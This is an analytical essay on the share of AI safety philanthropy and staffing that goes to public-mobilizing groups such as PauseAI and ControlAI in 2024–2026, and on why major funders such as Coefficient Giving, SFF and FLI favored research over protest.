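The philanthropy column is the better measure of what donors chose to fund, because no AI company was choosing between funding its own safety team and protests outside its offices.

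The narrow result is also hard to overturn. Commitments overstate what grantees spent in a year. If every Coefficient grant covered two years, half of its 2024 and 2025 commitments would come to about $260 million. Philanthropy would then fall to about $340 million, and the top of the narrow range would rise only from 0.23 to 0.29 percent. Mobilizing groups would have needed to spend $4.3 million to reach 1 percent of even the smaller $430 million total, almost nine times what PauseAI Global and PauseAI US spent.

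The share is even lower when measured by grants instead of budgets. FLI's $200,000 to PauseAI US is the only sizeable institutional grant to a mobilizing group with a publicly known amount. If FLI paid it in 2025, it was about 0.7 percent of FLI's grants that year and 0.05 percent of the $412 million in combined grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and FLI. PauseAI, PauseAI US and ControlAI don't appear on SFF's published list for 2025, but the list covers most, not all, of the fund's recommendations, so a small grant could be missing.

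SFF was more open to advocacy than that suggests. It recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public about AI, and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. The three evaluators on the fund's "Freedom Track" were responsible for $504,000 of Encode's $516,000, and the six on the main track for the other $12,000. SFF designed its process to fund things that at least one evaluator is excited about, so an unusual group needs only one strong supporter.

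Sacks's claim that distrust of AI is manufactured looks weak given these shares. At most about 3 percent of the philanthropic money in 2025 went to groups that try to mobilize the public or to FLI's public outreach, even counting all of ControlAI's lobbying. Including journalism grants and other communications work would raise the figure somewhat, but most of the money paid for research and for training researchers.

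### Where the new money went in 2026

AI safety philanthropy grew very fast in 2026. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical lab, was in line for more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, was in line for $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first talking to its founder, the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman.

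These grants all fund research or the recruitment of researchers. PauseAI Global's most ambitious expansion plan would have cost $3.5 million a year, about 2 percent of the grant to Resolution.

Coefficient Giving also sought founders for "ambitious AI safety initiatives" through *Project Tailwind*, which offers a bounty for successful referrals, a talent scouting program and pitch days. The call covers institutions as well as technologies. Its models for those institutions are aviation's certification authorities and incident investigators, medicine's trial regulators, and finance's independent auditors. A membership organization could presumably apply, but all of these examples are bodies of professionals.

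Separate money went into elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI regulation. That gift would have paid for the known mobilizing groups for forty years at their 2025 budgets. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Axios, October 14), Curi (2026) reported that AI safety groups and individual donors, including researchers at OpenAI and Redwood, had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the 2026 election cycle. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). The $48 million may include some of Anthropic's money, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

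Over the 2025–2026 cycle, the mobilizing groups' known spending comes to about $1.2 million, so AI safety donors put roughly forty times as much into candidates as into protest groups. One of these donors, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, told Curi that he stepped in after seeing Leading the Future, the industry's political network, raise money and back candidates. He didn't want politicians to feel they couldn't speak about AI because a rich opponent would go after them. Some of the donors' money could have gone to organizing instead, but industry spending may have brought it into politics, in which case protest groups would not have received it.

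### Whether mobilization's share rose or fell

Coefficient's AI commitments are the only large part of the total with figures from one source for all three years, so they are the best baseline for measuring a trend. The percentages below are relative to Coefficient's commitments alone, so they can't be compared with the shares in the earlier table.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI commitments | $168M | $351M | over $1,000M expected |
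| Known spending by mobilizing groups | under $0.45M | under $0.5M | about $0.73M, without Irreplaceable |
| Ratio | 0.27% | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| FLI's media and outreach | $1.9M | $5.8M | $8M for one campaign |
| Ratio | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Under the narrow definition, the share fell by about half in 2025 because Coefficient's commitments doubled while mobilizing groups spent only slightly more than in 2024. It probably fell again in 2026, though Irreplaceable's spending could change that. To keep the 2025 ratio, mobilizing groups would need to spend about $1.4 million in 2026, including about $700,000 from Irreplaceable. Pay for Irreplaceable's organizers up to the October walkout might total only about $135,000, but its other costs are unknown. Returning to the 2024 ratio would take about $2.7 million, which would require a much larger organization.

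FLI's advertising tripled in 2025, growing faster than Coefficient's giving, so the wide share probably rose that year. To keep pace with Coefficient in 2026, FLI would have to spend about $17 million on media and outreach, twice the budget of its "Protect What's Human" campaign. The middle share can't be tracked because the only evidence of ControlAI's budget is one rough comparison.

### The expected wave of donations

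The share could change again if AI companies go public, because founders and employees could then easily give away some of their wealth. Many of Anthropic's staff are sympathetic to AI safety, so the field expects much of the new money to come from them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. That projection covers every cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned listings. Coefficient Giving has also written that it was unclear how much money would arrive or when.

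Coefficient gave the possible wave of new donations as one reason for spending more now. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. By that logic, the groups that grow in 2026 will be best placed to use the new donations, and so far most of the growing groups are research organizations.

Even a tiny share of a very large sum could transform the protest groups, however. If 5 percent of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year. Mobilizing groups would receive $2 million to $5 million of that each year if they kept only their narrow share from 2025. The lower figure is about what the known groups have spent in total since 2023.

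## The share of AI safety staff who organize the public

Mobilizing groups received at most about 0.25% of AI safety philanthropy in 2025. Their share of the field's workers is larger, roughly 0.5% to 1%. Nobody has counted organizers directly, so this estimate combines two counts made for other purposes, one of advocates and one of the whole field.

Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws. In a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that the field did too much research and too little advocacy. He estimated that 202.5 full-time equivalents (FTE, where two half-time jobs count as one) in the United States were researching AI governance, the rules and institutions that control AI. Another 55.75 were advocating for it, or one advocate for every 3.6 researchers.

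### How Green-Lowe counted

Green-Lowe used organizations' websites, and sometimes LinkedIn, to sort staff into researchers and advocates by job title. He counted titles such as "researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research, and titles such as "government relations associate", "communications director" and "engagement specialist" as advocacy. He classified managers by his estimate of what their staff did, and split them evenly between the two categories when that was unclear. He divided operations, fundraising and other support staff in proportion to the organization's mix of research and advocacy. He counted anyone who seemed to spend only part of their time on AI as half a person.

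He covered people who appeared to favor some active governance of AI, whether or not they would call themselves part of AI safety. He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and organizations that mainly recruit people or run conferences. He also left out people at institutions abroad, unless their job title showed they worked on American policy.

Several of these choices move the ratio, and Green-Lowe gave enough numbers to see by how much.

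| Choice | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add the 22 staff of Epoch AI as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add CAIP's own 10 staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add both | 224.5 | 65.75 | 3.4 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British institutes | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Allow for researchers who do some advocacy | 182.5 | 65.75 | 2.8 |

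He described leaving out Epoch AI as conservative because it lowered the ratio. He also left out CAIP, because most of the field's institutional donors had turned it down and its staff would probably soon need other jobs. Leaving out CAIP raised the ratio, so the two omissions nearly cancel out.

The last row is his own adjustment. He guessed that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional, which moves 20 people's time out of research and adds the equivalent of 10 advocates. A policy analyst at a Washington think tank may well spend more than four hours a week briefing congressional staff, so sorting staff by title probably overstates the gap somewhat, but it would take a lot of unrecorded advocacy to close it.

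Green-Lowe kept his list private because some organizations prefer not to be known for working on AI risk, so the public can't check his individual judgements. He offered to show it only to people with a good reason to see it. He made the list in a few hours and called his decisions about who worked on AI governance snap judgements. He also had an interest in the result, since the first post in the series was partly an appeal for donations to CAIP. None of this makes the ratio wrong, and the table suggests that "about three to one" holds under most reasonable changes, but the decimal places mean very little.

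### Advocates are mostly not organizers

Green-Lowe identified advocates by job titles that lobbyists and communications staff hold. He didn't exclude organizers. He classed protesters' work with lobbyists' because protesters can also persuade legislators to write laws, but he published no separate figure for them.

If PauseAI US's three employees were all on his list, they made up about 5 percent of the advocates and 1.2 percent of everyone he counted. One of them, Felix De Simone, also lobbied Congress, so not all three worked only as organizers. He counted only staff at American institutions, so his list left out PauseAI Global, its European chapters and ControlAI's British staff.

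Readers who objected mostly disputed Green-Lowe's conclusion, not his numbers. One pointed out that money can move from research to advocacy much more easily than people can, because few people are good at both, and that each kind of work has diminishing returns. Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about technical research and was comparing only governance research with governance advocacy. After going back to an earlier post, the reader agreed with him. Another reader thought research still mattered a lot because the field lacked good enough answers, though less so if dangerous AI was close. A third liked the argument but not Green-Lowe's ranking of work by its distance from a change in the law. Green-Lowe answered that he wasn't attached to the ranking, and that the 200th study of AI risk has little effect when only about 60 advocates can use it.

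Green-Lowe's main argument was that support staff should be few unless the core team is large, just as a surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders but nearly useless to two. In his analogy, researchers are the surveyors and advocates are the builders. The same reasoning is less encouraging for protest groups. An organizer accomplishes more when more people are willing to volunteer, so hiring more organizers helps only if there are enough such people. Under the demand-side explanation, there may not be.

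A year later, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, made a similar case in *the current bottleneck is political will not research* (2026), but warned readers to discount it because CeSIA does the kind of work the post recommends. The post proposed moving from 3.6 researchers per advocate to one, or even to three advocates per researcher. Most of the new advocates would be insider lobbyists who talk repeatedly with between 100 and 1,000 decision makers, so the field could follow this advice and add hardly any organizers.

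### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese, who also compiled the grant totals, published the standard headcount of AI safety staff in September 2025. He estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in total. For 2022, he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

McAleese found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and described the final number as an intuitive guess. People who knew particular organizations corrected him in both directions:

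- Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center he had put at 10, counted about 18 technical staff.
- Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from advanced AI.
- A reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, against his 30.
- Others named missing Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label.

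One reader noticed that McAleese's new estimates for past years were much higher than his old ones, and suggested that the current figure might also be 50 to 100 percent too low. The revision is weaker evidence of this than it looks because, as McAleese explained, part of it came from using a simpler model in which every organization had always been its present size. The model gave DeepMind 30 safety staff in 2010, the year the company was founded. Still, an undercount seems more likely than an overcount, and 2,200 is a reasonable upper limit for 2025.

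Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. The CeSIA post still used both 2025 figures and added that about a fifth of the 500 non-technical staff were advocates, which would mean about 100 advocates worldwide. That fraction matches Green-Lowe's ratio for the United States, 22 percent of governance staff. The estimate assumes that other countries divide their staff as the United States does, and it applies his ratio to a total that includes about 85 government employees, whom he had left out.

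Olson (2026) gave a rough figure for AI companies as of March 2026, writing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. McAleese's lists included about 110 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If the right number were nearer 300, the field's total would rise to about 1,300, well within the range.

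### The organizers' share

McAleese's list gives PauseAI 20 FTE, the most of the nine groups he labeled as advocacy. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit also in that category, has 18. Together the nine have 79 people, about 16 percent of the non-technical total.

McAleese's count of 20 probably includes some unpaid people, since team pages often list volunteers alongside employees. The 20 can't all have been full-time paid staff. PauseAI Global spent less than $200,000 in an average year, or under $10,000 for each of 20 people. Even if the count included PauseAI US, the two organizations' combined budget was at most $25,000 per person, while PauseAI US paid its staff an average of about $87,000.

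A low estimate of paid staff at mobilizing groups in 2025 is five: three at PauseAI US, plus the director and deputy director of PauseAI UK. Dividing the $1 million upper limit on these groups' spending by PauseAI US's average salary gives a high estimate of about 12. The other definitions also count staff at ControlAI and Encode, which McAleese put at 10 and 7. ControlAI may have been larger, since a budget of $5 million, the top of the range implied by Fournes's remark, could support about 30 people at roughly $165,000 each including overheads. The wide definition also counts the Future of Life Institute's 10 staff, but only in the high estimate.

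The low shares divide the low staff numbers by 2,200, and the high shares divide the high numbers by 1,100.

| Definition | Staff in 2025 | Share of staff | Share of philanthropic money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5–12 | 0.2%–1.1% | 0.09%–0.23% |
| Middle | 22–49 | 1.0%–4.5% | 0.6%–1.7% |
| Wide | 22–59 | 1.0%–5.4% | 1.6%–3.1% |

If McAleese's figure of 1,100 is left unadjusted, the narrow share is 0.5 to 1.1 percent. This share counts everyone a mobilizing group employs as an organizer, including fundraisers and directors. At PauseAI US in mid-2026, only one of the three employees worked mainly as an organizer. Counting only staff whose main job is organizing would cut the narrow share by perhaps half.

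The middle share is too high because it includes ControlAI's lobbyists. One employee, Samuel Buteau, ran its Canadian campaign. According to the CeSIA post, he brought together a cross-party group of members of parliament who signed a public statement, and he prompted a series of hearings on superintelligence. These are impressive results for one employee, but they didn't require mobilizing the public.

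The 2026 share is harder to estimate. If the field kept growing at the rates McAleese found, 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for the rest, it had nearly 1,400 people by the autumn. The PauseAI organizations probably had 10 to 15 paid staff after their hiring, which is 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the field, about the same as before. Nine organizers at Irreplaceable would raise the share to between 1.4 and 1.7 percent, but only while the campaign lasts. Their work from late August to the October 20 walkout amounts to little more than one full-time job over a year.

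Organizers' share of staff seems to have held steady or risen in 2026, while their share of the money fell. Donors committed money that year faster than groups could hire, so organizers' share of staff may still fall as research groups fill their new posts. Recruitment also favors research. Research fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the CeSIA post said there was no comparable route into lobbying and didn't mention organizing.

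### Why the staff share is larger than the money share

The two columns in the table cover slightly different fields. McAleese's total includes about 135 people in government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, and the 110 at AI companies. Philanthropists fund few of these people. Excluding them leaves about 850 staff, of whom 0.6 to 1.4 percent work in mobilizing groups, roughly six times those groups' share of philanthropic money.

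The gap comes from a difference in spending per person. Philanthropists put $430 million to $540 million into the field in 2025, or $500,000 to $640,000 for each of those 850 people. The mobilizing groups spent $80,000 to $100,000 per employee.

The sixfold gap in funding per person overstates the difference in pay between researchers and organizers, and much of it comes from how the figures are put together. Spreading Coefficient Giving's commitments over two years lowers the total from $430 million to about $340 million. If the true headcount were also twice McAleese's, as that reader suggested it might be, the average would drop to about $200,000 per person. The gap would then be a little over two to one, which researchers' higher pay and computing costs could easily explain.

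If a funder moved $500,000 from research to organizing, research might lose one to three positions and organizing would gain five or six, at PauseAI US's costs. Mobilization's share of the money therefore understates its share of the labor, but even its share of staff is around 1 percent or less.

The wide definition reverses the pattern, at least at the low end, where the share of money can be larger than the share of staff. This is because the Future of Life Institute buys advertising, which costs millions but employs few people at the institute itself.

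### Whether volunteer hours should count

A count of employees misses the work that volunteers put into protests, including Fournes's two unpaid years at PauseAI.

If the count includes volunteers, however, it should also include the students, hackathon participants and fellows on short stipends who contribute to research but are missing from staff counts. Suppose 50 volunteers each help run chapters for 5 to 10 hours a week (an illustrative number, as no total has been published). They would add 6 to 12 FTE, about doubling the narrow count. If a typical fellowship lasts three months, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows supply 500 to 625 years of full-time work. Adding these volunteers and fellows to the 2025 estimate gives mobilization a share of about 0.6 to 1.5 percent, hardly different from the 0.5 to 1.1 percent for paid staff alone.

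An estimate of how much organizing happened should include volunteers, but an estimate of what donors chose to support should leave them out, because donors didn't pay for their time.

The number of volunteers reflects both the supply of organizing and the public's demand for it, which makes it hard to use in testing why protests are small. A chapter leader who volunteers every Saturday adds to the supply, but is also one of the few people concerned enough about AI to do so. A country could have only a handful of such people because no paid organizer recruited them or because there were few to recruit. Counting their hours as supply would hide some of the weak demand that the test is meant to detect. Paid staff are a better measure of supply because a funder can increase their number directly, whatever the public thinks about AI.

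The time people spend marching shouldn't count, since turnout is the result to be explained. Counting it would make little difference anyway. If 300 people marched for three hours, which roughly describes the London protest at its peak, they put in 900 hours in total, less than half of one organizer's working year.

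## Why major funders declined to back protest groups

The largest donors in AI safety have written almost nothing about protest groups. Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published any statement that names PauseAI, PauseAI US or Stop AI, or that explains why it hasn't funded them. One of its senior grantmakers has written in a personal capacity about public argument in general. Most other accounts of funders' reasoning come from people who asked for money and didn't get it, and their theories about funders' motives are even less direct evidence.

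### The decisions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported PauseAI US early on with speculation grants, which are quick awards outside its main round, but recommended nothing for the group in the main round of 2024. A general shortage of money explains this only partly, at best. Todd, one of that round's recommenders, reported that SFF allocated more than $19 million, including $1.6 million for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, against an initial target of $5–15 million, though he thought the good opportunities needed much more. One excited recommender can be enough for a grant, so it seems that nobody was keen enough on PauseAI US, though no recommender has said so publicly.

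Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is the only source on the position of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In an undated comment, she wrote that Open Philanthropy "gave me the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win. She didn't mention a formal application or a written refusal, so it's unclear whether Open Philanthropy turned her group down.

A reader took PauseAI US's fundraising troubles as a sign that the big funders weren't excited about it. Elmore objected that both SFF and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had funded her, and that her mix of donors was healthier than that of charities dependent on Open Philanthropy. The reader withdrew the remark and cautioned that a refusal can mean anything from strong opposition to a judgement that the group fell just below the bar for funding.

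FLI made the only known sizeable institutional grant to a mobilizing group, PauseAI US. It did not say in its grant notice why it chose the group, but the choice fits FLI's other work. FLI also advertises to the public, has its own 501(c)(4), and had already made a fairly large grant to Encode. Most of its money comes from one past gift, so it has fewer donors to worry about offending.

| Funder | Lobbying and public-pressure groups | Mobilizing groups | Published reason for its choice on mobilizing groups |
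|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, advised by Open Philanthropy | Large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation; Open Philanthropy decided against the Center for AI Policy | No known grant | None found |
| SFF | Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode | Speculation grants to PauseAI US, then nothing in the 2024 main round | None found |
| FLI | Encode, and its own 501(c)(4) | PauseAI US | Purpose of the grant only |

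### Progress behind the scenes

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, came closest to giving a reason. In a 2025 post that he labeled as his own view, he responded to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Muehlhauser thought most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, AI companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips. He wrote that public argument might be necessary but was only a small part of the work needed.

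He wrote that the greatest barrier to serious action was a lack of political will, and that people who share Yudkowsky's view should argue for it loudly and repeatedly. But he expected argument to have limited effect while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy, and its failures had killed few people.

Muehlhauser was discussing public argument, not grants to protest groups. His post counts against funding them only if past successes show where the next dollar would do the most good. That is doubtful, because insiders and researchers had nearly all the money. If mobilizing groups received 0.1 or 0.2 percent of the philanthropy, almost every success would have come from elsewhere even if organizers achieved as much per dollar. Some successes also came too early for protesters to have played any part. For example, the United States imposed its main chip export controls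 in October 2022, before PauseAI existed. The record is therefore weak evidence for or against organizing.

The case against funding protest groups also assumes that organizing wouldn't make the insiders more effective. Da Rui and Fournes dispute this in their June 2026 appeal for PauseAI Global. They describe a policy expert who convinces a member of the European Parliament in a briefing, but she does nothing because none of her voters has raised the subject and opposing a growing industry would hurt her politically. They say they saw this at their own conference in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

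This is a good reply to someone who already thinks political will is the main barrier, but the evidence for it is thin. A politician who wants to be polite without promising anything might well tell her hosts to find more supporters. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, didn't need a strong constituency. They argue that AI does, because companies and governments stand to gain much more from continuing to develop it.

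Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Muehlhauser's post implies that political will grows when AI visibly does harm or changes the economy. Da Rui and Fournes also expect a dramatic event to create an opportunity, but they think a movement has to exist beforehand to use it. Whether a funder should pay for organizers early depends on how fast a group could hire and train them after the event, and organizing is slow, which favors paying early.

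### Results that are hard to measure

Funders also often favor organizations with immediate, concrete outputs, according to a former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), Green-Lowe's lobbying group, which had applied for funding. CAIP had some of these outputs. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills. Yet the employee wrote that CAIP didn't really know whether this work had made a difference. A protest group, whose work is less directly tied to legislation, would find it even harder to tell.

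Green-Lowe replied that funders have no formal way to compare advocacy with research either. He thought people working on AI governance get almost no feedback, since civilization either survives or doesn't. His point is fair, although researchers at least produce papers that other experts can criticize, even if a good paper can still have no effect on the risk.

Organizers can measure intermediate results, such as how many volunteers they train and how many of those recruit others. PauseAI was slow to collect this data. It got its first participation figures in 2026, from its first campaign with Activoice, a tool for emailing representatives. Da Rui and Fournes say they previously had no way of tracking participation. In 2024, PauseAI could not have reliably told a funder how many people it had persuaded to act.

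By mid-2026 there were more results to report. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Around 80 people from fifteen countries had attended the Brussels training conference, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter. These numbers come from a fundraising appeal, but they measure the right things, and an outside evaluator could check them cheaply.

### Backfire and partisanship

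After talking to people who knew the funding world, the former CAIP employee concluded that few funders opposed advocacy outright, as the employee had first believed, but that many set a very high bar for it. These funders seemed to worry that a weak group could use up politicians' limited time and attention, and that advocacy is riskier than the average grant. Failed research usually just wastes effort, but failed advocacy can make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. A bad law is likely to last, because Congress has historically repealed fewer than one law outright per two-year term.

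Protest adds risks of its own. Da Rui and Fournes warn that the public could come to see the movement as opposed to technology in general, that newcomers could pull it away from its purpose, or that violent people could attach themselves to it. They consider the last risk potentially catastrophic if leaders respond slowly. The break with Stop AI's founders shows that a split over methods was a real danger, but also that the group was willing to enforce its rules.

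The reply to the partisanship worry is that AI was going to become political anyway. The industry didn't need provocation from protesters to form its political network, Leading the Future. Funders should therefore compare careful advocacy with the politics that would happen without it. The former CAIP employee accepted that the risks justify a higher bar for advocacy than for research, but not one as high as funders had set.

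Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that failing to involve the public may also be dangerous. It traced a violent attack to the same "doomer" writing that had inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Members of the public who dislike AI celebrated the attack, while AI safety insiders condemned it. The article suggested that this may have been foreseeable after a technical community began "sounding the alarm before building a broadly-appealing coalition". Da Rui and Fournes similarly predict that public concern without an organization will find more hostile outlets. Nobody can show that a larger movement would have prevented the attack, and it might attract more violent people. But the argument undermines the assumption that leaving the public alone is the safe choice.

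ControlAI's experience makes it harder to argue that talk of extinction puts politicians off. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalled that people had warned ControlAI about "downside risks" and recommended that it work on current issues instead. He thought they were wrong. In a little over a year, the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign on extinction risk and superintelligence. But ControlAI approached the lawmakers privately, so its results don't show how the same politicians would react to a march outside an AI company.

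### An unsettled demand

A funder who isn't sure which policy is right may hesitate to pay people to demand one. Muehlhauser attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology. Reasoning on his own, he had long thought that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, but he was more agnostic once he gave weight to other people's views. Someone in that position might naturally prefer research to a campaign for a worldwide halt, though he didn't say that this was why PauseAI went without a grant.

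Green-Lowe answered that the basic research is finished. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to decision makers. His argument is a stronger case for hiring people to write bills and lobby for them than for street protests.

Da Rui and Fournes give an answer that suits protests better. They call the pause a means rather than their final goal, and say they would back a better one if it appeared. Until then, they argue, a movement needs one clear demand because people can't rally behind a hedged list of options. The voters it organizes would also help pass any serious safety law.

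Those voters may not be so flexible. People who join to stop AI development may see a licensing law as surrender. In mid-2026 Elmore told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she didn't trust people who were reluctant to stop first and perhaps restart later. Her position is sincere, but it would worry a funder who hoped to use her supporters to win a compromise.

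Transformer argued that careful, hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does, can rally only a limited number of people. A funder who insists on such demands may get a small protest and then take the low turnout as evidence that the public doesn't care.

### Weaknesses of the applicants

In February 2024, PauseAI US organized a protest against OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. A critic who ran another AI safety nonprofit objected that this work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing veteran suicide. Some protesters, who had mostly come because of extinction risk, told him they felt misled when they found out. He judged PauseAI US harmful on balance and advised donors to give elsewhere.

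Michael Dickens, the donor who had questioned PauseAI US about its separation from PauseAI Global, read the same exchange and judged it less harshly. He agreed that the message was misleading, but he didn't think Elmore had meant to deceive anyone, and he thought both sides had communicated badly. He marked PauseAI US down slightly but didn't change its place in his ranking. He wrote that it was less competent than an ideal protest group but more competent than most that could exist. Dickens used the more relevant comparison, since a donor has to choose among groups that exist or plausibly could.

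PauseAI's international body had problems as well. It once claimed on its website that bad actors would more likely than not use AI to shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. Its leaders edited the claim after the same critic spoke to them, but he wasn't confident they had any process to prevent a repeat. By da Rui and Fournes's own account, before the new executive team took over, a leadership team of about twenty people shaped the group's direction, with different members at each meeting. A grantmaker in 2024 could reasonably have asked who would control a grant.

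Some of this comes from a lack of money, since a group that can't pay managers tends to be badly managed. But money doesn't reliably fix it. CAIP had enough money to hire staff, and people familiar with its funding said its biggest mistake was hiring too fast. It put people in roles that didn't suit them, lacked technical expertise, and lost two founding members early.

Disputes about leadership were continuing as of October 2026. The notes to Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* link to a "PauseAI leadership disendorsement letter" and list a discussion of PauseAI US's rules and red lines.

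### Whether grantmakers' backgrounds explain the choice

Green-Lowe's own explanation was that researchers run the grantmaking teams and like to fund research. To test this, he reviewed the public biographies of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He counted someone as a political expert only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years and had tried to persuade people directly.

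He found one person who clearly qualified as a political expert. He counted five close calls as half an expert each and ten people with minor experience as 15 percent of an expert each, for a total equivalent to 5 experts. The same method gave him the equivalent of 19 researchers, or almost four for each political expert. He thought this was connected to the three-to-one ratio of researchers to advocates in the field.

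Funders may be biased toward research, but the staff census can't prove it. Open Philanthropy might have hired researchers because it had already decided to fund research. Green-Lowe inferred bias partly by elimination. He rejected the other reasons for favoring research, which left the funders' personalities and relationships. Readers who find the worry about backfire even partly convincing won't accept that inference. He also left out the anonymous recommenders at SFF, the funder most willing to back advocacy. He answered the objection that funders consult outside political experts by saying that many of these advisers were quite junior and that grantmakers could ignore them without consequence.

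His remedy may do little for protest groups. Former congressional staff know how lobbying works, but there is no particular reason to expect them to rate street protests higher than researchers do, and they might well rate protests lower. A grantmaker who had built a union or a church-based campaign would be a better test of the theory, but Green-Lowe's definition doesn't distinguish such people from lobbyists.

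### Ties to Anthropic

Elmore accuses Open Philanthropy of wanting Anthropic to win. In mid-2026 she told Shapira more generally that people with equity in Anthropic or OpenAI "are kind of hoping that they win", and that this influences many core people in the field at some level. A pause would threaten the value of that equity. She also gave a non-financial motive, that people from technical AI safety want the problem to stay technical so they can handle it themselves.

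Open Philanthropy has family and financial ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, its former co-chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is Anthropic's chief executive. Dustin Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, led that same Anthropic round, yet SFF gave speculation grants to PauseAI US. A stake in Anthropic clearly doesn't rule out funding a group that wants to halt Anthropic's main business, which weakens the simplest form of the charge. Good Ventures funded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation.

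Muehlhauser also denied that Open Philanthropy shielded AI companies, and listed examples of its staff and grantees criticizing them. A reader noticed that the list included journalists at *Future Perfect*, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. Muehlhauser acknowledged the mistake and pointed to another grantee's criticism. Even a correct list would only show that Open Philanthropy tolerated criticism, which threatens a company's shareholders much less than a global ban on its next product.

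One commenter on the former CAIP employee's post suggested a subtler bias, comparing funders with newspaper owners, who don't need to censor anyone because they hire people who sincerely share their outlook. The former employee doubted that profit played a role and thought some major players believed the AI companies could be responsible, which would make lobbying against them look premature. A sincere belief like this would produce the same grants as a financial motive, so the public record of grants doesn't show which one was at work. Neither does Elmore's one-line account of her dealings with Open Philanthropy.

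### Good Ventures' limits and its reputation

Good Ventures doesn't fund everything its advisers like. According to Todd, by the 2024 round it had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, the rationality community (including the forum LessWrong), outreach to high schools, and what he called "post-alignment" causes, such as the possible sentience of digital minds. He didn't list protest groups, but they could have been among the organizations he described as below the funding bar "for whatever reason".

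Todd guessed that Good Ventures' exclusions left many groups in his categories with access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money, and that these groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round. Protest groups would have been competing for the same smaller pool if Good Ventures was in practice closed to them.

In late 2024 Muehlhauser confirmed one of these limits, saying Good Ventures had told his team that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said that his team recommended such projects to other donors instead, that millions of dollars were available for them, and that good projects were scarcer than funding. One critic thought this understated the problem. He expected Open Philanthropy's estimates to be least accurate where Good Ventures had strong opinions about reputation, because its staff couldn't risk repeatedly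 disagreeing with their main donor.

Funders may have avoided protests to protect their reputations. Marches are public and hard to control, and critics such as David Sacks could easily attack a billionaire who paid for them. A donor might also decline to fund protests to protect the protesters' credibility. No funder appears to have given either reason, so this is a guess.

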